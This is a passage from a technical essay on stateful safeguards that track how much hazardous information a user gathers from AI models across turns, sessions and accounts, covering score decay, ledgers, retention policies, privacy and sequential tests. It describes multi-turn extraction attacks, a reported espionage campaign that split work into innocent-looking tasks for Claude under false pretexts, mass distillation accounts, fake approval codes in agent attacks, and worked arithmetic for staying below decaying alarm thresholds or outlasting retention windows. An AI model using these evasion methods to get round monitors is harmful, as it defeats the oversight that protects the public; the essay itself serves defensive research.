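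Chauhan and Revankar tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic conversations, each with 20 turns and between four and eight attempts to extract part of a secret. It detected 90% of them, on average at the ninth turn, with no false blocks. Llama Guard, which judged each turn separately, detected 12%. The test is small and they wrote the conversations themselves, but the large difference supports adding up weak signals. In the attacks that NIMBUS missed, the leaks came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the limit.

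Chauhan and Revankar warn that the budget guarantees nothing, because their estimator approximates a lower bound on the information revealed and a guarantee needs an upper bound. If the total is 8 bits under a budget of 10, the attacker may still have learned 10 bits or more. NIMBUS also tracks only one conversation, so an attacker can reset the total by starting another.

Someone defending a password knows exactly which secret to protect and can generate decoys for it. A monitor for hazardous knowledge would lack this advantage, because nobody can write out every hazardous project. Adding answers together also suits passwords better than projects, because each new character narrows down the same secret, and a monitor that conditions on earlier replies can give a repeated character little or no weight.

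### How much the last piece adds

The union handles repeats correctly, but like the checklist, it weights all pieces equally. Suppose the project works only with all five pieces, and the user has a probability *g* of finding or guessing each missing piece without the model. If *m* pieces are missing and the chances are independent, the chance of completing the set is *gᵐ*.

| Distinct pieces from the model | Chance if *g* = 0.9 | Chance if *g* = 0.5 | Chance if *g* = 0.1 |
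|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 3 (the repeater) | 73%–81%: see below | 25% | 1% |
| 4 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 (the collector) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The repeater still lacks D and E, so the repeater's chance is 81% when *g* is 0.9. If one of the model's three pieces is also wrong, three pieces are missing and the chance falls to 73%. The same error would lower the chance to 12.5% when *g* is 0.5 and to 0.1% when *g* is 0.1.

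If the pieces are easy to find elsewhere, each one from the model adds a similar, small amount, and the union is a reasonable approximation. If they are hard to find, the last piece accounts for most of the increase. With *g* = 0.1, the first four pieces together raise the chance to 10%, and the fifth adds the other 90 percentage points. The union's scores of 3/5 and 5/5 greatly understate the difference between the repeater, at 1%, and the collector, at 100%. The leakage formula gives the last piece slightly more weight, because it multiplies by the final belief. If the belief follows the last column, the fifth piece contributes 10.6 of the total leakage of 11.5.

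Addition still works here on a logarithmic scale. Each new piece multiplies the chance by 1/*g*, so it adds ln(1/*g*) to the logarithm of the chance, regardless of the order in which the pieces arrive. A repeated piece adds nothing. A monitor could therefore add up the distinct pieces, giving more weight to those that are harder to find, and convert the total into a probability before deciding how close the user is. The weights would be rough estimates, and the calculation ignores the skill needed to use the pieces.

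The monitor also has no way to detect which pieces a user already has. Dwork gives the example of a database that reports average heights. Someone who knows only that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height once the database supplies that average, although the average contains no information about Turing. Similarly, a person who has found A to D in textbooks needs only one answer from the model. The union then gives that person a score of 1/5, even though the project is complete.

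## Whether hazardous information clears with time

A monitor that adds up answers also has to decide how long each answer counts. A dose of most drugs stops counting once the body has removed it, but the answers a user has saved remain available. Some of what a monitor records about the user, however, goes out of date.

### Why saved answers never reach a steady state

A drug reaches a steady state only if the body eliminates it. Otherwise, its level rises with each dose. Information likewise accumulates for a user who saves every answer, because asking about piece B does not remove piece A, and waiting a month between queries does not change what the user ends up with. Exposure rises until the user has all five pieces of the project, then stays at that level.

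This ceiling is easy to mistake for a steady state. Suppose each answer supplies one of the five pieces at random. The average number of distinct pieces after *n* answers is

5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ),

which is 3.4 after five answers, 4.5 after ten and 4.9 after twenty. A drug's peaks follow the same curve, with the leftover fraction *f* in place of 0.8. But the drug levels off because the body is removing it, whereas the pieces level off because most of the later answers are repeats. The difference becomes clear when the doses or queries stop. After four half-lives about 6% of the drug remains, while the user still has every piece.

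A lifetime dose is therefore a better model than a steady-state level. Doctors count old doses of doxorubicin because the damage outlasts the drug, and there is a similar reason for a monitor to count old answers, except those that repeat earlier ones. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, works this way, permanently keeping each component it records for a user.

Someone who saves nothing may forget most of an answer within weeks, and practical skills fade without practice. But people working towards a harmful project have every reason to keep notes, and can ask the same harmless-looking question again if they lose them. The provider can't inspect the notes, so it has to assume that they exist to make a cautious estimate.

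### A tutor that remembers what it has revealed

AI tutors provide some evidence on what happens when a safeguard keeps no record of earlier sessions. They are supposed to help students without giving away answers, but a student can get around this by asking for one step of a problem per session. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) describes a ledger that records which steps the tutor has revealed to each student across sessions. Before the tutor replies, the system works out which steps the student could now derive. It withholds the reply if these include the final answer or exceed a set share of the solution.

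A simulation of 3,000 problems compared the ledger with a gate that applies the same rule but resets its count every session. About a third of the attempts to collect an answer step by step got past the resetting gate, whether the limit was 75% or 25% of the steps. With the ledger, tightening the limit from 75% to 25% cut the success rate of these attempts from 33.0% to 13.6%. The tighter limit also reduced the share of problems that weaker honest learners completed, from 95.2% to 85.9%.

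Tests with two small language models as tutors were less favourable to the ledger. Both the ledger and the resetting gate let through 6% of step-by-step attempts with one tutor and 7% with the other. The problems had only four steps, so a limit of half the solution was already hard to get around. A permanent record probably matters more for long projects spread over many sessions.

In tutoring, Muttineni and colleagues stop counting a step against a learner who shows that they can do it, because the learner is making progress. A misuse safeguard should still count what the user already knows, because a user who shows that they already have piece A is one piece closer to completing the project.

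### What does go out of date

Some hazardous information loses its value over time. Details of a software flaw help an attacker only while some computers remain unpatched, which might be days for a web browser that updates itself and many years for equipment that nobody maintains. The decline begins with the patch, so a half-life counted from the date of the answer would be wrong. A monitor could instead count the information in full until the patch comes out, then reduce its score as people install the update. Facts about chemistry or biology have no equivalent of a patch. They may become easier to find elsewhere, which reduces the uplift from giving them to the next person, but a user who already has them can still use them.

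Evidence about intent also weakens with time. A request refused yesterday is better evidence of the intent behind today's question than one refused three years ago, since people change jobs, finish courses and lose interest. A time scale of months to a few years seems plausible, but this is a guess about how long people's plans last.

Reassuring evidence also becomes outdated. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) describes a web security system that infers from past observations what each user is allowed to do. Evidence from each source decays at its own rate, and old observations eventually stop supporting a permission unless new evidence refreshes them. By the same reasoning, a monitor that disregards an old suspicious request should not rely indefinitely on old proof that the user works in a laboratory.

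Providers delete their records on a fixed schedule. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven years. Deleting a record lowers the provider's estimate of a user's exposure but does not change the exposure itself.

### What a decaying score allows

A monitor can make old entries fade by reducing its running score by a fixed fraction each day. The formula for repeated doses then gives the score. Suppose the half-life is 30 days and an alarm goes off at 10 units. The fraction left after one day is *f* = 2^(−1/30) = 0.97716. If a user adds *d* units every day, the score approaches

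*d*/(1 − *f*) = *d*/0.02284,

which is about 43.8 times the daily amount. Setting this equal to 10 gives *d* = 0.228. A user who adds 0.228 units a day has a score of about 5 after 30 days, 7.5 after 60 and 8.7 after 90, and it finally levels off at 9.98, just under the alarm line. Over a year that user receives 0.228 × 365 = 83 units, more than eight times the alarm level. A running total without decay would have reached 10 on the 44th day.

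A user can get even more by starting with a large amount, the equivalent of a loading dose. Someone who takes almost 10 units on the first day, and then 0.228 a day to replace what fades, has about 93 units by the end of the year.

| Half-life of the score | Highest steady daily rate without an alarm at 10 | Units received per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.943 | 344 |
| 30 days | 0.228 | 83 |
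| 90 days | 0.077 | 28 |
| 365 days | 0.019 | 7 |
| No decay | None | The total can never reach 10 |

An alarm on a decaying score limits how fast a user collects units, but not the total. That is appropriate when the harm repairs itself, as with a drug that strains an organ only while its level in the body is high. If a harmful project needs 20 units, the alarm only delays it, by about 88 days at a steady pace or 44 days if the user begins with a large batch. A user who works slowly enough can stay below the alarm threshold without knowing the settings.

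A designer who wants to limit the total has to choose a period and calculate the half-life from it. Suppose a user must stay below 20 units in one year. The user could reach 10 on the first day, so the score can fade by no more than 10 units over the rest of the year, which requires a half-life of about 250 days. The user could still reach a total of 30 units by the end of the second year.

### Apple's renewed privacy budget

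Apple built a system that limited the rate of privacy loss but not the total. In 2016 it began using differential privacy to learn which words and emoji people type, adding random noise to each item on the device before sending it. Apple did not publish the size of its privacy budget, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) by examining the program's code and configuration files and watching it run.

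Each item had a privacy loss (ε) of 1 or 2, which is within the usual range in research. But the system could send more than one item a day, because each of four features had its own daily allowance:

| Feature | Loss per item | Items per day | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

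The feature for links into apps did not seem to work on the Mac yet, so the practical maximum there was 6. The budget renewed every day and any unused part carried over, so a user who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 emoji items over two days. Under basic composition, the permitted loss was 16 for each day since the user opted in, or 5,840 after a year, with no lifetime limit. Tang and colleagues called on Apple to disclose the rate and to set sensible defaults for each day and for the life of the device.

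The figure of 5,840 is the most the system allowed, and Apple may have learned much less about any one person. Apple attached no user or device identifiers to the reports, which should make it harder to combine one day's items with the next day's. Tang and colleagues left open how much protection this gives. In misuse monitoring, the equivalent would be a user who is anonymous to the provider but keeps every answer, so the anonymity would protect only the user.

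Apple has since changed the numbers. A test version of iOS 11 permitted a daily privacy loss at least 29 higher than before. Apple's later *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 and a maximum of two contributions a day for lookup hints and typing suggestions. If the 4 applies to each contribution, the loss for each feature could be 8 a day. Apple now publishes these limits, which answers part of the earlier criticism, but they are still daily limits. According to MacStories, Apple now also uses differential privacy to improve its Apple Intelligence features, with data from users who have agreed to share it.

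### Signals that fade and signals that persist

FinHarness, a safeguard for AI agents that handle financial tasks, lets weak evidence fade and keeps strong evidence. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, update the score for a user's requests at each turn of a conversation with the rule

new score = max(current signal, *γ* × previous score),

where *γ* is normally 0.7. This is a half-life of just under two turns. For example, pushing the agent to finish quickly and suddenly asking for a more powerful action are weak signals, which together score at most 0.30. That is enough for the system to warn the agent that the conversation is "uncertain". After one quiet turn the score is 0.21 and the warning disappears, and after four it is 0.07, which counts as safe.

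Three other signals, which Jia and colleagues call structural, do not fade: a made-up approval code, a false claim that the agent is in test mode, and a reference to something that has no basis in the conversation. Once any of them occurs, *γ* becomes 1 for the rest of the session. A made-up approval code scores 0.70, above the 0.5 threshold for unsafe, so the attacker cannot clear the warning by making small talk. The distinction makes sense because a made-up approval code has far fewer innocent explanations than impatience does.

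Because the rule takes the larger of two numbers instead of adding them, ten weak signals in a row still score 0.30. FinHarness separately adds up evidence over the agent's last five steps and sends the next decision to a stronger AI judge if the total exceeds 1.0. In one attack, every step scored 0.22, so the total reached 1.10 on the fifth step. Steps that scored 0.20 could continue indefinitely without triggering the stronger judge, for the same reason that 0.228 units a day never sets off the alarm in the earlier example.

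FinHarness reduced the success rate of 107 simulated attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the decay rule contributed. Even the signals that persist last only one session, so an attacker who starts a new one begins with a score of zero.

### The case for letting suspicion fade

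If suspicion scores never decay, small amounts add up until everyone who uses the model enough triggers an alarm. Suppose an ordinary user accidentally adds 0.05 units a day to their score. Without decay, the score reaches the alarm level of 10 after 200 days. With a 30-day half-life, it levels off at about 2.2.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this effect in simulated security logs from a large technology company. The system combined weak signals about each person, device or program into a risk score. Lengthening the score's half-life from 1 hour to 24 hours raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day. A large increase is expected if harmless signals arrive steadily and add up, because the average score is then proportional to the half-life. Canale concludes that risk scores should decay quickly, which is good advice for break-ins that unfold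 over hours. However, the main simulations covered only 36 hours, so they could not include an attacker who works for months.

Fairness is another reason to let risk scores expire. A student who asks alarming questions during one course should not face extra refusals ten years later, nor should someone whose teenager once borrowed their account. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security system for AI agents in which each risk entry expires after a set time, to treat high risk as "a time-bounded operational condition" and not as a permanent label on the user. While the risk is high, the system first adds warnings and then blocks dangerous tools. Once the entries expire, users get normal service back without having to appeal.

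These arguments apply to guesses about a person's intentions, but they are much weaker for records of which pieces of information the person received. If a user received piece C two years ago, the record of that is as accurate now as it was then.

### A permanent ledger and a decaying one

A monitor could therefore keep a permanent record of the pieces each user has obtained and a separate suspicion score that decays. Several published systems have parts of this design. Isak and Dressman argue that intent and capability should be separate signals, but Magnet itself tracks only capability. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, track both the information that has built up in a conversation and recent changes in how often the model refuses, but they do this within one session and merge the signals into one score. A simple weighted average of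 their signals recognised harmful conversations little better than chance (0.60, against 0.5 for chance), though a trained model that combined them did much better.

The tutoring system is the closest precedent. It keeps a ledger of revealed steps and also counts how often it has refused a learner on a given problem. After each refusal, it more readily treats a new request as a version of the same problem. In the simulation, this reduced successful attacks that used renumbered problems from 27.1% to 10.6%. A record of suspicious behaviour can therefore make a record of content more effective. But Muttineni and colleagues describe no decay for the refusal count. Keeping both a permanent record of pieces and a decaying suspicion score across sessions is an untested proposal.

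The main advantage of keeping a permanent ledger of the information a user has obtained, separate from a decaying score for alarming messages, is that it can detect someone who gathers hazardous information slowly. Suppose a user obtains pieces A to D of a five-piece set in January, at one unit each, and asks for piece E 330 days later. In a single score with a 30-day half-life, the four units have shrunk to 0.002, so the request for E looks like a first request. The permanent ledger still contains four of the five pieces. A user who sent one alarming message in January and obtained nothing has an almost clean record by December, because the score has decayed and the ledger is empty.

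Suspicion can fade the way confidence does in *Springdrift* (2026), a memory system for AI agents. It stores each fact with its original confidence and applies a 30-day half-life only when the agent looks the fact up. Because the original value is kept, an investigator could recalculate old suspicion with a different half-life. But this would weaken the fairness argument, because the old accusation would still be on file. A provider that wants suspicion to actually expire has to delete the record.

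False entries in a permanent ledger also never expire, so they accumulate. Suppose the classifier wrongly records any given piece in one session out of a thousand. After 1,000 harmless sessions, a user has a 63% chance of a false entry for piece A. If the errors are independent, the chance of false entries for all five pieces is about 10%. A second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce the chance for piece A to about 0.1%, but two classifiers that read the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Users would also need a way to have false entries removed.

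Storing only a list of pieces protects privacy better than storing conversations, just as the tutoring ledger keeps values and solution structures without the text. But if experts later identify a new dangerous project, the provider cannot check earlier answers against it unless it kept them. The list is also sensitive, since it links a named person to parts of a weapon or a cyberattack that they may never have thought of building.

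The hardest case for two ledgers is a patient attacker who avoids looking suspicious. If the alarm requires both a nearly complete set of pieces and a high suspicion score, the attacker can wait. With a 30-day half-life, a suspicion score of 8 falls to 1 in 90 days, and the attacker can then ask for piece E. If a complete set alone triggers the alarm, it will also flag professionals who collected the same five pieces for their work. Separating the ledgers lets a provider choose for each project whether to risk missing an attacker or flagging professionals.

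## Whose exposure is counted across sessions, accounts and providers

A body takes in every dose, but an AI provider has to decide which queries came from the same person before it can add them up. It can link queries by account, payment card, network address and other signals. Linking too few makes a person who is collecting harmful information in pieces look like several harmless users, while linking too many makes several harmless people look like one dangerous user.

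### Six ways to group queries

Suppose one person asks for A and B in separate sessions on a personal account, for D on a second account paid for with the same card, and for C on a work account. The person gets E from another company's model. Colleagues have also asked for A, D and E for ordinary reasons.

| Queries grouped by | Pieces counted together | What the grouping misses | Whom it can wrongly join |
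|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One at a time | Every other session | Almost nobody |
| Account | A, B | Second accounts | People who share a login |
| Card, device or network address | A, B, D | Other cards and devices | Households, universities, a reseller's customers |
| Organisation | A, C, D, E | Personal accounts | Colleagues |
| Similarity | Depends on the wording and subject | Pieces that look unrelated | Strangers with the same interest |
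| Several providers | All five, if the companies find every link | Books, and models that run on the person's own computer | People whose details match by accident |

Of the ways a single provider can group queries, grouping them by organisation gives the longest list. That list is also the most misleading, because this person asked for only one of the four pieces on it.

Even a single session can be hard to reconstruct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether AI agents exceed their users' instructions. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't connect them into one sequence or automatically pause the conversation. A monitor for human misuse would have the same difficulty.

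Exposure is usually counted per account. Magnet, the detector that keeps a permanent list of the pieces each user has obtained, groups sessions by user ID. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker does not spread queries over several accounts, and they leave linking accounts by network address or similar signals to future work. In the example, Magnet would score the personal account two out of five. Counting by account can also attribute too much to a user. Anthropic has seen misuse involving stolen business credentials, and in such a case an honest employee's record would include the thief's queries.

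Cards, devices and network addresses can link a person's accounts, but a family may share a card and a whole university may share a few addresses. Wrongly linking two people can badly distort a score that counts the distinct pieces of information they have collected between them. If a complete list has five pieces and two strangers each have three, chosen at random, there is a 30% chance that their combined list is complete.

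Requests can be grouped by similarity without identifying who sent them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups similar requests from any account and has a language model examine a group when enough suspicious material has built up. This could catch an attacker who opens a new account for every request. It relies on the parts of one attack resembling each other, which is plausible for a break-in where every part concerns the same target, but pieces A to E might come from five different fields. Thirty students with the same homework may also send more similar requests than a careful attacker would, and a group of similar requests doesn't show that any one person has received all the answers.

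Investigators can also group activity by hand. Anthropic (2026) assigns misuse to "Generative Threat Groups", its internal labels for actors it has observed abusing AI. One label can cover many accounts, but investigators can apply it only after someone notices the misuse.

### An espionage campaign in small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

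The operators had built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The program tracked the attack and combined results from many sessions, so the full plan existed only outside the model. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

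Brown and colleagues say that Anthropic found the misuse by "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". According to the company's own account, however, it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. Most of the work of linking evidence across sessions therefore seems to have happened after detection.

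That order matters for slower misuse. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests at several operations per second, far faster than a person could type. Someone who asks five questions in five months would not stand out. The case is good evidence that investigators can link sessions and accounts once they have a reason to look and if the records still exist, but much weaker evidence that routine monitoring would notice someone gathering information slowly. Even this conspicuous campaign succeeded in some of its break-ins.

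### Distillation through 24,000 accounts

The second case involves far more accounts, but it concerns copying a model rather than obtaining hazardous knowledge. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude, in breach of its terms, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

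| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

This averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look strange for a busy software developer. The prompts could look ordinary too. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The pattern became clear only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

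Anthropic linked the accounts in several ways. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and had synchronised traffic. Details attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The developers reached Claude through commercial resellers, whose networks replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that treated the whole network as one user would have counted those customers' requests as part of the distillation campaign.

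The case shows how easily a determined group can obtain accounts, and a group seeking hazardous knowledge could do the same. The methods for detecting distillation may not work against such a group. Distillation requires a huge number of similar answers, so it leaves a repetitive pattern, but someone who needs five different answers has no reason to ask the same question twice. If five accounts each asked one relevant question, they would be very hard to find by looking for high volume.

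### What providers do now

OpenAI's plans for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, explicitly account for distributed misuse. Its analysis of cyber threats considers users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, it supports judging people by the help they have accumulated.

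OpenAI acts mainly on accounts. When an account reaches a risk threshold, software reviews it in more depth, and sometimes a person does too. The review can consider repeated attempts and escalation over time. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do or ban it. The company also trained Astra to follow stricter refusal rules, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts that seem risky. A separate feature, safety context, combines warning signs from different conversations, and OpenAI tested it on cases of possible self-harm and violence. The company describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool" in a field where the same work can help attackers and defenders.

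These measures respond to signs of danger, which someone collecting harmless-looking pieces may never show. Providers may have deleted the earlier queries before anyone has a reason to review them. OpenAI normally keeps its API abuse logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for the company's most capable models, after which the records are deleted automatically. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for two years and their safety scores for seven years.

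OpenAI and Anthropic can both keep records longer if the law requires it. OpenAI can also do so to protect people from harm, and Anthropic can do so during a safety investigation.

Under these rules, providers keep alarming conversations for years but may delete innocuous ones within weeks. This makes sense for most misuse but works poorly against a project split into harmless-looking pieces. If a provider deletes unflagged queries after 30 days, a person who asks for one piece every 31 days finishes in about four months, and the records never contain more than one piece at a time. Users can also delete the evidence themselves in products that save their history. In its business products, Anthropic erases deleted conversations from its storage within 30 days, and incognito chats on the same schedule unless they are flagged.

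Thirty days is long enough to catch faster campaigns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. It also mentions espionage and extortion, which a classifier can detect only by analyzing many requests together.

Under zero-retention contracts, the provider does not keep even the 30-day record on its own systems. Since its partial retreat, Anthropic has let eligible businesses use the Fable models under such contracts for their internal work, but this exemption is temporary. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of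 them.

OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, is similar, but OpenAI receives alerts and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to look. Anthropic's approach suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using an employee's password. It would work poorly if the customer were a front company for the attackers, because the attackers would receive the alert. Anthropic can reduce that risk by choosing which customers are eligible, and its other enforcement systems continue to cover all traffic during the temporary exemption.

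OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify them in writing first, which is fair to honest customers but would warn dishonest ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that none of this covers ordinary ChatGPT users.

After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. These indicators can help another company recognise the same network of accounts, but they don't show which pieces each person has received. A provider would need a shared list of those pieces to connect piece E with the other four.

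### Limits on pseudoephedrine

American pharmacies already keep a running total of this kind for pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant that criminals can turn into methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits each buyer's shop purchases to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. The buyer shows photo identification and signs a log, which the seller must keep for at least two years.

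The law doesn't require the pharmacist to guess anyone's intentions. An adult who takes the highest dose on the label, 240 mg a day, uses 7.2 grams in 30 days. The monthly limit is therefore enough for one person taking that dose every day but not for two, so a parent buying for a family can reach it without misusing the drug.

When pharmacies kept separate logs, a buyer could easily get around the purchase limit by visiting several on the same day. Many states therefore adopted a shared electronic log, the National Precursor Log Exchange, which checks a buyer's recent purchases at other shops and alerts the pharmacist to refuse a sale that would exceed the limit. AI providers have no comparable shared log.

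Criminals responded by recruiting more buyers, a practice called smurfing. Each member of a group buys a legal amount and hands it to one person, so ten buyers can collect 90 grams a month without any of them exceeding the limit. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that discoveries of methamphetamine laboratories had fallen after the sales restrictions but later risen again. It attributed the rise mainly to smurfing and to a new method of making the drug in small batches. It also found that electronic tracking had helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratories.

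This is fairly discouraging evidence about per-person limits, but it doesn't show that they were useless. Without tracking, the number of laboratories might have risen further, and investigators could follow up names from the logs. The limits also forced criminals to recruit helpers, who cost money and may talk to the police.

An AI provider would find accumulation harder to track than the pharmacies do. Pseudoephedrine is a single substance measured in grams, and every buyer has to show ID. AI answers have no agreed unit, and opening another account is usually much easier than recruiting another buyer. The 30-day window also suits AI answers less well than tablets, because saved answers aren't used up.

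### The privacy objection

A log of AI queries would contain almost anything, unlike the pharmacy log, which contains purchases of one kind of product. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, divorces, religious doubts and trouble with the police, often because they do not want to ask anyone they know. Several years of queries could reveal more about someone than their friends know.

Distributed misuse makes the problem worse because its parts look harmless. Without a list of dangerous pieces to check against, a provider that wanted to recognise A to E later would have to keep everyone's ordinary questions in case some turned out to matter. Nearly all the people in that database would have done nothing wrong, and some, such as a novelist researching a poisoning or a nurse checking a lethal dose, might stop asking legitimate questions.

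Once a record exists, other people can demand it or steal it. In 2025, the New York Times and other plaintiffs in a lawsuit asked a court to make OpenAI keep all user content indefinitely, for reasons unrelated to preventing misuse. OpenAI objected. The request covered people on the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT, while business customers with zero-retention agreements were exempt, so the people with the least power to negotiate also had the least protection. Governments also request data, and Anthropic regularly publishes figures on the legal requests it processes.

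Linking accounts intrudes on privacy in a way that storage alone does not. Someone may keep a second account so that an employer or relative who can see the first doesn't see questions about an illness or an abusive partner. A monitor that links the two by payment card undoes that separation. If companies then shared their records, one mistaken match could cut a person off from every major model without review by a court or regulator.

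Shared accounts create a different injustice. If two flatmates use one login and each asks for some of the five pieces, the combined record attributes all their requests to one person. A pharmacist can check a customer's face, but a provider that receives only text usually can't tell which flatmate is typing.

### Keeping less and correcting mistakes

One reply is to store a list of which pieces of harmful projects a user has received, instead of the conversations. Isak and Dressman represent each session as a row of yes-or-no entries, one for each item on a list that experts wrote in advance. A user's record combines these rows, marking an item "yes" if any session supplied it. With 40 harmful projects of five pieces each, the record would have 200 entries. If someone had asked only about divorce and debt, every entry would be "no", and a thief or litigant who obtained the record would learn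 nothing about either subject.

This greatly reduces what the provider stores, but software still has to read every conversation to fill in the entries. That will not satisfy people who object to automated reading, though people who mainly fear leaks, subpoenas or curious employees have more reason to accept it. A safety score reveals even less than a list but is less useful.

Rules about access can also help. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its employees can read the conversations it retains from business customers under the 30-day rule. If its software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The pseudoephedrine law goes further by restricting the use of its logs largely to enforcing the limits and recalling unsafe products. A similar law for misuse records would answer part of the objection better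 than a company's promise, since a company can change its policy.

Short retention protects users' privacy, but it also hides accumulated exposure when someone waits 31 days between questions. A provider could delete the text after 30 days and keep only the list of pieces for longer. If a user then disputed an entry, however, the provider would no longer have the conversation needed to check it. Under OpenAI's system, a business customer can appeal by sharing records from its own storage, but a member of the public may have no copy. One compromise would be to keep the text of only those sessions that added a new piece, and to tell the user how long they have to challenge the entry.

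Users would also need a way to contest the links between accounts. Someone whose record includes a flatmate's questions may agree that the listed pieces of information were given out but dispute that one person received them all. Providers have a reason to keep their linking methods secret, since attackers would learn what to avoid, but users can hardly challenge a link they don't know exists.

Providers could limit the intrusion by counting pieces within each account and searching for linked accounts only when one account has collected several. The espionage case followed a similar order, with detection first and most of the linking afterward. The person in the opening example has two pieces on one account and no more than one on any other, so a threshold of three pieces would never trigger a search. With a threshold of two, the provider would find D through the shared card, but it would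 also look into the other accounts of every student who happens to have asked about A and B.

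## Thresholds, false alarms and what happens when one is crossed

Once a provider has linked a person's queries and added up their scores, it has to choose a total at which to act. Some security software already uses plain totals. Splunk's Risk-Based Alerting, which Corll cites, adds every anomaly to a risk score so that many small ones eventually raise an alarm. With AI queries, a plain total mostly catches heavy users.

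Suppose a researcher sends 200 queries a day with an average suspicion score of 0.01, and a misuser sends 20 a day with an average of 0.05. The researcher's total rises by 2 a day and reaches an alarm threshold of 10 in five days. The misuser's total rises by 1 a day and reaches it in ten. If the threshold were raised to 100, the researcher would still reach it first, in 50 days rather than the misuser's 100. Making the scores decay over time doesn't help either, because the researcher's total would level off at twice the misuser's.

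### Wald's test and Page's running sum

Factory inspectors had a similar problem, and statisticians solved much of it in the 1940s and 1950s. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets an inspector examine items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

To apply it to queries, suppose a classifier marks 1% of an ordinary user's queries as suspicious and 5% of a misuser's. A marked query is five times as likely from a misuser, so it adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the score. An unmarked query is slightly more likely from an ordinary user, so it adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.04. If the score reaches an upper line, the test declares the person a misuser, and if it reaches a lower line, the test clears them. Wald's approximate formulas for the lines are

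upper = ln((1 − β)/α), lower = ln(β/(1 − α)),

where α is the acceptable chance of accusing an ordinary user and β the acceptable chance of clearing a misuser. With α at 1% and β at 20%, the lines are 4.38 and −1.60. Three marked queries close together cross the upper line, and 39 unmarked ones in a row cross the lower line.

The test ends once it clears someone, so a person who begins misusing the model on the 40th query escapes it. That matters little for a batch of goods, which stays as it is, but people change. E. S. Page's CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), published in 1954, keeps going indefinitely. After each query with score *x*, the monitor updates its sum *S*:

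*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − κ).

The allowance κ lies between the average scores of ordinary use and misuse. Dividing Wald's increments by 1.65 gives *x* − κ, with κ = 0.025 in the example of 1% and 5%. With κ = 0.02, the researcher's sum drifts down by 0.01 per query and stays near zero, however many queries they send. The misuser's sum rises by 0.03 per query, or 0.6 a day, and reaches 10 in about 17 days.

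*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons' results, explains that the sum never goes below zero so that a series of good results does not delay the detection of later bad ones. Without this floor, the researcher's sum would be −200 after 100 ordinary days. A thief who then took over the account and behaved like the misuser could continue for 350 days before the sum reached 10.

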